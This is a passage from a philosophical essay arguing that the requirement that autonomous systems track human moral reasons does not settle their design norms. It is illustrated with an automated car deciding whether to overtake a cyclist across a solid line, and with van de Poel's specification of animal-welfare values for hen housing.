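# Why the requirement that autonomous systems respond to moral reasons does not fix their design norms

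## What does it mean for an autonomous system to respond to human moral reasons?

Meaningful human control is control over an autonomous system that is good enough to keep people morally responsible for what the system does. An autonomous system, in this sense, is any machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a car on autopilot, an armed drone that selects its own targets, or a software agent that answers its owner's mail. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, credits the British organisation Article 36 with putting it at the centre of that debate, with a series of papers arguing for a legal duty to keep such control over individual attacks. Philosophers and engineers have since applied the idea to cars, surgical robots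 and diagnostic software. In one influential version, a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in its circumstances. What that requires of a machine depends on the meaning of "responding to a reason", which comes from a theory of human responsibility.

### Why a human in the loop was not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that keeping people responsible takes more than putting a person "in the loop" to approve serious actions or be able to stop them. They borrow the example of an operator who presses a launch button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The launch depends on the operator, who lacks the information to judge the target and has no real alternatives to choose from. Other operators may have adequate controls but misunderstand what the machine can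 do. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so convicting the button-presser would be both unfair and difficult. This could leave a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and nobody meets the conditions for answering for it.

Speed and volume add to the difficulty. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that supervisors often have to watch systems that work at a speed and scale far beyond human capacities. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply this point to AI agents, which plan and act over many steps. They imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each reply, she has hardly delegated anything. If she reviews only the overall pattern, she will see some harms only after they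 have happened.

By 2018 many scholars and governments had accepted the principle that humans should keep meaningful control over weapons. But they had no theory of what this meant, so policy-makers and designers could not tell which regulations and guidelines followed from it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply that theory. They also wanted engineers to be able to design for it, which is the aim at issue here.

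### Guidance control

Philosophers have long asked what control people must have over their actions to be responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from compatibilism, the view that a person can be responsible for an action even if it has an ordinary causal explanation. Compatibilists do not think responsibility requires a special uncaused power that only humans have. If it did, handing a decision to a machine might immediately end human responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt the compatibilist theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that responsibility requires "guidance control".

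Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains the idea with a car. A driver decides to turn right and does so, unaware that a steering fault would have sent the car right even if they had tried to turn another way. The driver still guides the car to the right for their own reasons, just as they would in a working car. Fischer concludes that responsibility depends on how the action actually came about and does not require the power to bring about a different outcome.

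To examine how an action came about, one holds fixed the mechanism that produced it (ordinary deliberation, say) and varies the reasons. The mechanism is responsive to reasons if the person, deliberating in the same way, would have chosen differently in a range of cases where there was good reason to. Fischer separates recognising a reason from reacting to it, and a person can do one without the other. An agoraphobic may see that someone in the street needs help, accept that he ought to go out, and still stay indoors. Responsiveness comes in degrees, and Fischer and Ravizza require a "moderate" amount.

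Guidance control also requires ownership, which means that the mechanism must be the agent's own. A hypnotist could install a process in someone's head that responded well to reasons, but the resulting actions would not be fully that person's. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which involves seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for those choices. For example, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision.

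All this concerns a single human mind. To apply it to drones and cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they cite philosophers who hold that the mind itself extends beyond the brain. That view is contestable, but the argument probably doesn't depend on it. A commander who sends a drone acts by means of the drone even if the commander's mind doesn't extend beyond the brain.

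### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn reasons-responsiveness into the tracking condition, under which a system that makes decisions must respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to whichever human moral reasons are relevant in its situation. They take the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to explain how knowing something differs from merely being right about it.

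Their example is a Wimbledon final. A viewer fetches a coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match against Nadal, and switches off, convinced that he has won. In fact rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumes and Federer wins again. The viewer's belief is true, and she had good grounds for it, but she does not know who won, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost. For a person to know some proposition P, Nozick requires that P be true, that the person believe it, and that two conditionals hold:

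- If P were not the case, the person would not believe P.
- If P were the case, the person would believe P.

These are subjunctive conditionals, claims about what would happen in situations that may never arise. The plain "if–then" of elementary logic would be too weak, since it counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. For a targeting system instead of the viewer, P could be "there are children at the target". The system tracks the presence of children when it would register them if they were there and would not register them if they were absent.

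A well-known image classifier shows how a system can perform well without responding to the relevant reasons. It told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. In the 2018 retelling, the classifier sorts new photographs without error, and people discover only later that it relies on snow. In the original experiment, reported in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on twenty hand-picked photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. The errors were a husky in the snow and a wolf without any. Ten students still trusted the classifier to work well in the real world; after the researchers added explanations of the individual predictions, three did.

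Those two errors show that both of Nozick's conditionals are false of the classifier. It should have answered "wolf" when the picture showed a wolf and not when it showed a husky, whatever the weather. If all ten photographs had followed the pattern of the training set, the classifier would have scored perfectly, and both conditionals would still have been false. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking, at least when it covers a narrow range of conditions.

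Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system is under meaningful human control only if it follows both the relevant facts and the moral reasons of the relevant people. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons change, and the system's behaviour should change too. A system can meet either requirement without meeting the other. A drone with excellent sensors follows the facts but not the reasons if its software gives no weight to the presence of children. Another drone may have the right reason built in, as a strict rule against firing near children, but it will still break the rule if its camera cannot pick them out.

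A machine can respond to reasons in this sense without understanding morality. On Baum and colleagues' purely counterfactual account, tracking a reason means that a change in the reason would change the system's behaviour. Engineers can test for that from the outside. *CARE-Drive* (2026) proposes such a test for driving decisions made by vision-language models, which process images and text together. These models offer no intermediate steps that an engineer could inspect and compare with human reasons, so the test checks whether their decisions vary systematically with reasons that humans have stated explicitly. But somebody has to list those reasons before the test can begin, because Nozick's conditionals define how behaviour must relate to a reason without specifying which reasons to use.

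### Tracing

Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver may be incapable of responsible choice at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to when they decided to drink, knowing they would drive later.

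Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail without any ill will. The programmers of a weapon know its limits and assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together they have all the understanding that the condition requires, but no single person has both parts of it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, find the same split between the maker of a partly automated car, who knows its weaknesses, and the driver, who has accepted responsibility in the terms and conditions. Tracing thus has implications for training and the division of labour, but it adds little about how the car should behave at a junction, which is a matter for tracking.

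### What belongs to the system

"System" has a wide meaning in this framework. For Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, a driving system includes the drivers and vehicles, the roads, signs and traffic lights, and the surrounding social, legal and political institutions. They argue that traffic lights count, even though the condition refers to human reasons, because infrastructure and traffic norms reflect the intentions of the designers, policy-makers and societies behind them. A car that stops at a red light is therefore responding indirectly to people.

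The wide meaning gives designers more options. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that cannot safely deal with pedestrians and cyclists could remain under meaningful human control if planners gave it a separate lane where it never met any. Designers can also change driver training and licensing. The wide meaning also affects the debate about weapons, where some critics hold that a human operator must decide on each individual attack close to the time it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda has proposed instead that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow an established targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control through procedures before an attack. But they doubt that present procedures are good enough, because they doubt that commanders can now understand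 such weapons well enough to satisfy tracing.

The drawback of this flexibility is that when the system includes the road authority and the legislature as well as the driver, it may have to track the reasons of all three, and those reasons may conflict.

### Reasons, design norms and design requirements

A reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. For example, a child playing near the kerb is a reason for a driver to slow down. Kozlovski observes that writers on meaningful human control use the word broadly, to cover goals, plans, intentions, norms and values. It is a separate question whether they mean the considerations people act on or the ones that really count.

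A design norm is a rule about what a system must do, allow or avoid in a kind of situation. For example, an automated car must slow down where children are playing. A design requirement is specific enough for an engineer to build and test. An illustrative requirement is that the car must not exceed 20 kilometres an hour within 30 metres of a child its sensors have detected. Design theorists arrange norms and requirements as steps in a values hierarchy. Each step adds something the previous one did not contain, here a speed and a distance.

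The tracking condition is more general than all of these. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer it as their first design guideline and in the same passage call meaningful human control "context- and norm-dependent". They write that whether a system is under such control depends on which moral reasons are relevant, whose reasons the system should track, and how responsive it must be. In their view, an automated car should always obey the official traffic rules and sometimes follow unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not one driver's private reading of those conventions. They accept that people who agree on the condition can still disagree about whether a given system meets it, because they disagree about which norms the system ought to follow. Eight years later, Baum and colleagues still describe the framework as leaving open the choice of reasons and agents. Two teams of engineers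 could therefore start from the same condition and the same facts about the road, answer these questions differently, and write different rules for the same car. Each team could claim with some justification to have met the condition.

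## How can one requirement lead to design norms that contradict each other?

An invented case shows how two teams can write rules that no car could obey together. An automated car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 15 kilometres an hour on a country road. A solid line runs down the middle for the next 2 kilometres, and the country's traffic code forbids drivers to cross it. The car's sensors reach far enough to establish that the opposite lane is empty. Staying behind the cyclist for the whole stretch would take 8 minutes, compared with 2 minutes at 60 kilometres an hour. The lane is 3 metres wide and the car is 1.8 metres wide, so the car must cross the line to pass the cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare.

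The scenario in *CARE-Drive* comes from a real video of a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta. The car followed a cyclist for a long time on a road divided by double solid yellow lines, although the other lane was visibly empty. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed 18 experts on automated vehicles a similar scene and added a passenger who had to reach a meeting on time.

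### Three norms for one road

A design team might write any of these norms for the car:

- Never cross a solid line.
- Overtake whenever the opposite lane is clear and the cyclist will have at least 1.5 metres of space, whatever the line.
- Let the driver decide whether to overtake, and carry out the decision.

A team that chooses "never cross" can appeal to the reasons of the legislators and the road authority, who judged overtaking too dangerous here and may know about a hidden farm entrance that the sensors cannot detect. Other road users also rely on cars keeping to the line. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, argue that an automated car must be predictable to the people around it. They cite a study that found automated vehicles 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be hit from behind, probably in part because of where and when they stopped.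 Several of the experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed treated obedience to traffic law as a moral baseline. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would presumably choose this norm too, since they want automated cars to obey all official rules.

The case for "overtake when clear" starts from the purpose of traffic rules. Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, advised the European Commission to look into exceptions for automated cars. In their *20 Recommendations*, they described traffic rules as "a means to road safety, not an end in themselves". The cyclist has a reason to want the car gone, because being followed closely is unpleasant. *CARE-Drive* puts the threshold of discomfort at 10 seconds, and here the car would follow for 8 minutes. The passenger and anyone queueing behind would also like to arrive sooner. *CARE-Drive* reports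 that a clear majority of experts recommended overtaking in its version of the scene, despite the legal prohibition. Santoni de Sio co-wrote the Commission report with thirteen others. He isn't contradicting himself, because the report only asks for exceptions to be investigated. But accepting the tracking condition evidently did not settle the question for him.

A team could also defend the norm "let the driver decide." The driver knows how urgent the trip is and may have to answer for what the car does. One expert told Suryana and colleagues that cars should fit their users' expectations on matters such as whether to overtake. The team could add that keeping a person responsible was the original purpose of meaningful human control.

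Nozick's conditionals offer a way to check these claims, by asking whether the car would behave differently if a given reason were different. A real car would combine any of these norms with collision avoidance. Taken on their own, they give the following answers:

| Would the car behave differently if… | the line were broken? | a lorry were coming? | the driver changed their mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
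| Never cross | Yes | No | No |
| Overtake when clear | No | Yes | No |
| Driver decides | No | No | Yes |

Each car tracks the reason its designers had in mind and fails to track the reasons the other teams care about. The "never cross" car behaves the same when a lorry appears because it was staying behind the cyclist anyway. The "overtake when clear" car would pass the cyclist on any road with enough room, so the line makes no difference to what it does. A critic has to say which column matters before calling one of these cars a failure.

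*CARE-Drive* had to make that choice before testing anything. Its first stage looks for the model and prompt style that most often reproduce the experts' recommendation, over 30 runs each. The experts recommended overtaking, so a model that stayed behind every time out of respect for the law would have scored zero. The researchers needed some reference decision, and the majority view of experts is a sensible one, but a high score at this stage therefore shows agreement with a norm the researchers had already selected.

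### The structure of the problem

Let R be the tracking condition and F the facts about the road, the cyclist and the traffic code. Let N1 be the norm "never cross" and N2 the norm "overtake when clear". A set of requirements is consistent, given the facts, if some possible design would satisfy all of them. The cyclist case then has this structure:

- R, F and N1 are consistent.
- R, F and N2 are consistent.
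- R, F, N1 and N2 together are inconsistent.

A general requirement underdetermines its specification when the requirement and the facts leave open several sets of norms that cannot all be followed. Here, the requirement (R) and the facts (F) are consistent with each of two sets of norms, N1 and N2, but no design can follow both. R and F therefore do not imply N1. If they did, every design that satisfied R in these circumstances would also satisfy N1, so none could follow N2. The same argument shows that R and F do not imply N2.

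N1 and N2 contradict each other only because N2 requires the car to overtake and the oncoming lane is empty. If N2 merely allowed overtaking, the car could stay behind the cyclist and break neither norm. If a lorry were approaching, the car would stay behind the cyclist under either norm, so two cars built to different norms could behave identically in heavy traffic and differ only when the road is quiet. The "driver decides" norm will conflict with one of the other norms on every trip, and the driver's choice determines which one.

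The three lines describe the tracking condition as it stands, with no added premise about which reasons outweigh others. A critic could object that one of the first two lines must be false, because the condition requires a response to the *relevant* reasons, and perhaps morality settles which those are. If the law does outweigh eight minutes of discomfort and delay, a car that overtakes is not responding properly to the relevant reasons, and N2 conflicts with R after all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give this objection some support. They deny that their condition is morally neutral, because establishing which reasons are relevant means establishing which norms and values a system should follow. But the condition does not include the premise that the law outweighs the delay, so a team that prefers N2 can reject that premise while accepting the condition word for word.

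### Five choices left open

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the first three choices below to designers, and the cyclist case reveals two more.

1. Which reasons count? Suryana and colleagues sorted their experts' answers into thirteen categories, among them safety, legal compliance, efficiency, comfort, fairness and environmental responsibility. A team that admits only safety and legal compliance will find little reason to overtake. A team that also admits comfort and efficiency will find several.

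2. Whose reasons count? The definition requires only that they belong to humans. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system need not track its operator's reasons in all circumstances, provided it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others in the chain, such as designers, programmers or legislators. On the country road, the candidates include the legislator, the cyclist, the passenger and the drivers queueing behind.

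3. How much responsiveness is enough? A "never cross" car can do something about the cyclist's discomfort by dropping back from 10 metres to 40. Its designers might call that a sufficient response, and the cyclist might not.

4. How should the car settle conflicts? Two teams could agree on everything so far and still disagree here, because both might count the law and the cyclist's comfort but rank them differently. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a procedure in which the car acts on the driver's immediate intention unless it conflicts with a more remote reason, such as a law. If the driver wants to pass the cyclist, this car stays behind. They add that other policies might favour individual freedom and give users more control, and under such a policy the car could pass. *CARE-Drive* wrote its own ordering into the prompt: avoiding physical harm always comes first, and the model weighs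 the remaining reasons against each other.

5. Which part of the system should carry the norm? So far the car has carried it, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the environment and social institutions as things to design too.

Where a norm is put can change the problem considerably. Instead of programming the car to overtake, a licensing authority could train drivers to recognise when to take over and pass a cyclist themselves. The road authority could build a cycle path, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles. The car would then never meet the cyclist, and the two teams would have no reason to disagree on that road. If the road authority decided that overtaking was safe after all, it could repaint the line as a broken line, and both cars could pass.

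These measures change F, the facts. N1 and N2 still conflict on the next road with a solid line and a slow bicycle, and somebody has to decide whether to pay for the measures there. The measures also introduce new moral reasons. One of the experts interviewed by Suryana and colleagues warned that lanes reserved for automated vehicles could exclude people who cannot afford such a car. A norm that looks harmless when built into the road may therefore be unfair in a way it would not be in the car's software.

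### Similar problems

Engineers are used to requirements that leave them some freedom, most of it harmless. Two cars could follow "overtake when clear", one measuring the gap with cameras and the other with lidar, which uses laser pulses. The manufacturer has to choose, but the cyclist gets 1.5 metres of space either way. The choice between N1 and N2 affects how the car treats the cyclist and everyone else on the road, so unlike the choice of sensor, it can't be left to engineering convenience.

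Vagueness is a separate difficulty from the conflict between N1 and N2, because in the invented case the lane is empty and the line is plainly solid. "Clear" does have borderline cases, since a lane with a lorry a kilometre away may or may not be clear. A designer can deal with these by setting a threshold, such as a minimum time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to meet at their current speed and course. *CARE-Drive* cites driving data in which people finished overtaking with an average of about 3.3 seconds to spare before meeting an oncoming vehicle, and uses 8.5 seconds as a more conservative figure. The choice between those thresholds affects safety.

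The two teams' disagreement does not depend on missing information either. On a real road, the car might be unsure what lies beyond a bend or whether the cyclist is about to swerve, and better sensors would help. In this example, the relevant facts are stipulated to be known. Better sensors would make both teams more confident in the same description of the road, but they would still write different rules.

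Moral disagreement is harder to separate from underdetermination because the two usually occur together. Suryana and colleagues found that some experts regarded traffic law as a strict baseline, while at least one thought it should sometimes yield to safety or fairness. But underdetermination concerns what a requirement implies, whatever people think. If everyone preferred N2, the tracking condition would still not imply it, and their agreement would have to rest on some further shared belief. People can also disagree where nothing is underdetermined. Someone who thinks a car should simply obey its owner rejects the tracking condition itself, and would do so even if it had only one reading.

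Kozlovski's reasons underdetermination occurs when the relevant reasons show neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. Underdetermination of specification, however, can arise even when the reasons clearly favour one side. Suppose that overtaking is the better choice on this road, all things considered. A team could still have written "never cross" and defended it under the tracking condition, because the condition does not include the weighing that makes overtaking better.

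### Is every general principle like this?

This problem may not be unique to autonomous systems. The principle "drive with due care" doesn't settle whether a driver should pass a particular cyclist either, and people manage to live with it. Reed and colleagues explain that British law defines careless driving as driving that falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, which leaves much to interpretation. If every general principle is compatible with conflicting rules, the cyclist case may show only that the tracking condition is a general principle.

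The objection is right about the logic, since the three lines about R, F, N1 and N2 would look much the same with "drive with due care" in place of R. But the cases differ in when somebody has to fill the gap and how many cars the answer covers. A human driver fills it while driving, for one car, using experience and a general understanding of the road. The police then have discretion too, and Reed and colleagues note that a minor breach may lead only to a warning. Makers of automated cars have to decide more in advance. As Suryana and colleagues put it, these vehicles have to encode such trade-offs systematically across all vehicles. If a manufacturer chooses N2, every car with that software will cross solid lines whenever the stated conditions hold, and its records will make each crossing identifiable.

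If a manufacturer trains the car on examples of human driving instead of writing a norm, the choice of examples sets the norm, though less openly. A car trained on drivers who cross solid lines to pass cyclists will probably learn to do the same, while one trained on law-abiding drivers will probably learn to wait. Reed and colleagues add that a car trained this way would not infer the values behind the behaviour, so it would have no principle to apply in a new situation. It also could not justify its decision after a crash.

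The purpose of the tracking condition also matters. "Drive with due care" is meant for people who can exercise judgement and whom courts can correct, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant the tracking condition to guide designers. A requirement that permits both N1 and N2 is incomplete for that purpose, even if it is no less determinate than other principles of its kind.

The tracking condition is incomplete, but it still rules out some designs. It rules out a car that stays behind the cyclist only because its software misclassifies bicycles as slow lorries, and a car that passes with a few centimetres to spare because it has no way to take account of a cyclist's safety. An inspector could reject both cars without deciding between N1 and N2. But a cyclist who knew that a third car satisfied the condition would still not know whether it was going to overtake.

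## Why does a specific design norm not follow deductively from the requirement?

A norm follows deductively from a requirement and the facts if nobody can accept both and reject the norm without contradiction. "Never cross" does not follow deductively from the tracking condition. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, has studied the same difficulty in ordinary engineering, where designers must turn a value such as safety or privacy into something they can build. In a 2013 chapter, *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, he argued that requirements do not follow deductively from values, using housing for laying hens as his main example.

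### From animal welfare to square centimetres

Many industrial farms keep laying hens in battery cages. The designers of early cages mainly valued economic efficiency, which they expressed in requirements about how many eggs each hen produced and how much feed that took. Critics later objected that the cages neglected animal welfare, and the European Union began to regulate them. But an engineer cannot deduce how large to make a cage from the principle "respect the welfare of hens".

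Part of the answer came from ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural surroundings. Their descriptions of what hens need there led to norms that hens should have enough living space, a nest to lay in, somewhere to scratch and take dust baths, and a perch to rest on. Governments then put figures on these norms. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's account of a lecture by van de Poel, gives one version, in which each hen has at least 450 square centimetres of floor, less than a sheet of A4 paper, and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

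This arrangement is a values hierarchy, with the value at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Each level can have sublevels. The tracking condition is a norm rather than a value because it specifies what a system must do, but it belongs fairly high in the hierarchy.

Designers move down the hierarchy by specification, which adds content about the context, and up it by asking what each item is for. A cage gives each hen 450 square centimetres of floor for the sake of living space, and hens should have living space for the sake of their welfare. This relation runs one way, since nobody promotes welfare for the sake of 450 square centimetres. Working upwards can expose values that nobody wrote down. Someone who found only the old requirements about eggs and feed could infer that the designers had been pursuing efficiency.

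Van de Poel divides specification into two steps, and each leaves a gap. The first goes from something good to something that people ought to do. In lecture slides also entitled *Design for values*, he defines values as properties that correspond to reasons for a positive response. There is such a reason if a car is safe, but probably not if it is red. The reason is *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts in favour of a response but other reasons may outweigh it. Knowing that welfare is a value therefore gives a designer a reason to favour a cage that provides more of it, but does not establish which response is right or what to do when the better cage costs twice as much.

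The second step goes from a norm to a figure. The figure of 450 square centimetres per hen does not follow from the meaning of "enough living space", because a regulator who thinks a hen needs 600 understands those words just as well. Justifying the norm does not automatically justify the figure either, since 450 may be the wrong number even if hens' welfare matters a great deal.

### Different conceptions of the same value

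Before anyone measured a cage, the ethologists had chosen to define welfare as the fulfilment of needs that animals have in natural surroundings. In a note to the 2013 chapter, van de Poel observes that philosophers might question whether "natural" surroundings exist and why they should set the standard. Few people would count killing as part of human welfare just because humans once felt a need for it. He adds that one could instead define welfare by how animals feel, and perhaps measure it by their stress. A designer who took that view might look for the group size or lighting that kept hens calmest, and might leave out the dust bath if hens without one showed no more stress.

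Further research would not necessarily settle the matter. *Science, values and animal welfare* argues that there is no purely objective way to combine the attributes of welfare, which limits what science can establish about overall welfare. The paper therefore recommends that scientists concentrate on identifying and preventing particular problems. Suppose hens in one type of housing have more space and hens in another have fewer injuries. Researchers can measure both differences accurately, but the overall ranking depends on the relative importance of space and injuries.

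Conceptualising a value means clarifying what it is, largely without regard to a particular context, such as defining a hen's welfare as freedom from distress. Specifying it means saying what it demands in a context, such as limiting a cage to five hens. Operationalising it means choosing a measure of how well a design realises it, such as the level of a stress hormone. Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Design for values and the definition, specification, and operationalization of values*, deny that operationalising a value makes its assessment objective, because people choose the measure by making further value judgements.

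Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, shows how much depends on the conception with the example of a health app that must protect privacy:

- If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible, store it anonymously where it can, and delete it after some time.
- If privacy is control over one's information, the app may collect more, but users need an interface for deciding who sees what and for changing their minds.
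- If privacy means that information flows only where people would find it fitting, as from patient to doctor but not from patient to employer, the designers must establish those expectations first and build them into the app.

An app that deletes a patient's records after a month could satisfy the first conception but frustrate a patient who wanted to keep them, which matters under the second conception.

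Van den Hoven, one of the two philosophers behind the tracking condition, makes a similar point about democracy. In *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) argue that a social media platform for deliberative democracy, in which citizens reason together, needs a completely different architecture from one for direct or "liquid" democracy. In a liquid democracy, people can vote themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust, so the platform would need a way to lend votes and take them back. A deliberative platform wouldn't need this, but it would need somewhere for opponents to answer each other. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven conclude that engineers have to assess rival conceptions of a value, and sometimes develop new ones, as part of their work.

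The Delft Design for Values Institute post criticizes van de Poel's diagram for having no level for the choice between conceptions of a value, and proposes a fourth level for it between values and norms. The criticism seems fair, and it also applies to meaningful human control, because the tracking condition is one conception of control among others. Someone who accepts the tracking condition would write different norms from someone who thinks control means approving every action, even if they agreed about every reason relevant to driving.

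### What makes a specification adequate?

Van de Poel thinks some specifications are better than others. In moving from a value to norms, he requires each norm to be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together to be a sufficient one. A norm requiring farmers to advertise their eggs as humane would not be appropriate, because advertising does nothing for the hens. A norm requiring only nests would be appropriate but insufficient. In the next step, a design requirement can narrow the norm's scope, its aims or the actions that serve those aims. In the slides, adequacy depends on whether meeting the requirements counts as an instance of respecting the value.

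That question helps catch bad specifications, but two competent people can answer it differently. Regulators who favour 450 square centimetres and those who favour 600 would each say that their figure counts as respecting the hens' need for space. Van de Poel accepts that people can often reasonably defend more than one specification. In his abstract, he refers to conditions under which a specification is "adequate or at least tenable", and more than one specification may be tenable.

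Designers can use this freedom to avoid a conflict between values by finding another adequate specification, which van de Poel calls "respecification". Suppose a farm needs to keep 20 hens per square metre to stay in business. At 450 square centimetres each, 22 hens fit into a square metre, but at 600 only 16 do, so welfare and efficiency conflict only at 600. According to the slides, respecification can relax values and norms unacceptably. A regulator who chose 450 only because farms could afford it would remove the conflict without learning anything about how much room a hen needs.

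A specification can also be adequate within a project that someone rejects as a whole. After van de Poel's lecture, an audience member asked whether people who cared about hens should design battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that the choice of what to design matters morally, but said that his method starts after that choice.

### Richardson's definition

Van de Poel drew on the philosopher Henry Richardson, who set out the idea in "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems" (1990) and developed it in a book, *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*. Richardson defines a specified norm as one that adds clauses about what to do, where, when, how or by whom, and is such that anyone who satisfies it also satisfies the original norm. DeMarco and Ford, in *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006), explain that Richardson calls this second condition "extensional narrowing"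 because fewer types of action satisfy the new norm.

The condition excludes some plausible candidates. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress offered "Follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant" as a specification of respect for autonomy. An advance directive is a document that states what treatment a person wants if they later become unable to decide. Richardson objected that connecting the rule with the principle takes a relatively complex argument. DeMarco and Ford add the case of a patient who changes their mind before losing the capacity to decide, but never updates the document. A doctor who follows the document obeys the rule but fails to respect the patient's autonomy, so the rule is probably not a specification of the principle.

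Set notation shows why specification differs from deduction. Let S(N) be the set of all possible designs that satisfy a norm N, given the facts.

- N′ specifies N only if every design that satisfies N′ also satisfies N, so S(N′) ⊆ S(N).
- N′ follows deductively from N only if every design that satisfies N also satisfies N′, so S(N) ⊆ S(N′).

If both lines hold, the two sets are identical, so N′ permits exactly the same designs as N. A specification that rules out any design N allows therefore cannot follow from N. The general norm can be inferred from the specific one, but not the reverse. If 450 square centimetres is enough, a cage with that much floor has enough space, but a cage with enough space need not match the specification's layout, height or method of measurement.

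The norm "never cross a solid line" is consistent with the tracking condition but does not by itself specify it in Richardson's sense, because a car with a flat battery meets the norm without responding to anyone's reasons. Floor space is likewise not enough on its own, since a hen can have plenty of room and nowhere to lay. Usually only a whole set of norms can satisfy Richardson's condition, which is why van de Poel asks whether the norms are sufficient together. Two teams with otherwise similar lists might add different norms, one "never cross" and the other "overtake when clear", and both end up with a set that satisfies the condition.

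Specification also differs from choosing means to a fixed end. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, uses the example of Aramis, a French transport project of the 1970s and 1980s. A traveller would sit down, enter a destination and ride there with no changes or intermediate stops. Many commuters would want this, but no supplier could bid for a part from that description alone. The planners first had to finish deciding what they wanted. Engineers given the tracking condition as their brief are in a similar position, because they cannot choose the most efficient means of satisfying it until they know what would count as satisfying it.

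### Applying a rule and weighing reasons

Suppose parents who are Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs. Someone who treats "respect parents' decisions" as a rule without exceptions can deduce that the doctors must respect the refusal. But another rule, "protect children from serious harm", supports the opposite conclusion just as directly.

Beauchamp's solution is to specify the first rule so that doctors must respect the refusal unless it amounts to abuse or neglect or violates a right of the child. If refusing the transfusion is neglect, the revised rule no longer protects the refusal, and the conflict disappears. This can only be a specification if the original rule was never strictly universal, since an exception would contradict a rule that held in every case. In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) allows for such exceptions by denying that the norms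 people start from must hold for every possible act. This gives another reason why deduction is unavailable, since a rule that holds only generally does not imply what to do in a case that may be an exception.

The other familiar method is balancing, in which people decide which consideration weighs more in the case at hand. They might conclude that the child's life outweighs the parents' wishes, without changing either rule. Richardson thinks that balancing by intuition is arbitrary. According to Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, he accepts that people can do it but objects that it lacks a rational grounding. DeMarco and Ford reply that balancing need not be intuitive, because people can give reasons for ranking one value above another. They also argue that specification often relies on hidden balancing. The finished rule mentions neglect and rights,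 but it doesn't include why a child's right should always override the parents' choice, or how the severity of the illness and the chance of success affected the decision.

DeMarco and Ford persuasively criticize the hidden reasoning, and designers could answer that criticism by publishing their reasons with the rule. But a machine that weighs reasons afresh in each case would still leave them with a choice, because somebody has to supply the weights. In an example from van de Poel's slides, three designs receive scores for privacy and explainability. Design A ranks first when privacy has a weight of 3 and explainability a weight of 2, but design C ranks first when those weights are swapped.

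| Design | Privacy score | Explainability score | Total with weights 3 and 2 | Total with weights 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 17 | 13 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 16 | 19 |

In both columns, the result follows deductively once the weights are set. But the instruction to take privacy and explainability into account is compatible with either set of weights, so it implies neither result.

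### Writing down the hidden premises

A critic may say that specification only looks non-deductive because people leave out some of their premises. With those restored, the floor-space requirement follows strictly:

1. The housing must respect the welfare of hens.
2. Housing respects the welfare of hens only if it meets all the needs they have in natural surroundings.
3. Hens have a need for living space in natural surroundings.
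4. Housing meets that need only if each hen has at least 450 square centimetres of floor.
5. Therefore, the housing must give each hen at least 450 square centimetres of floor.

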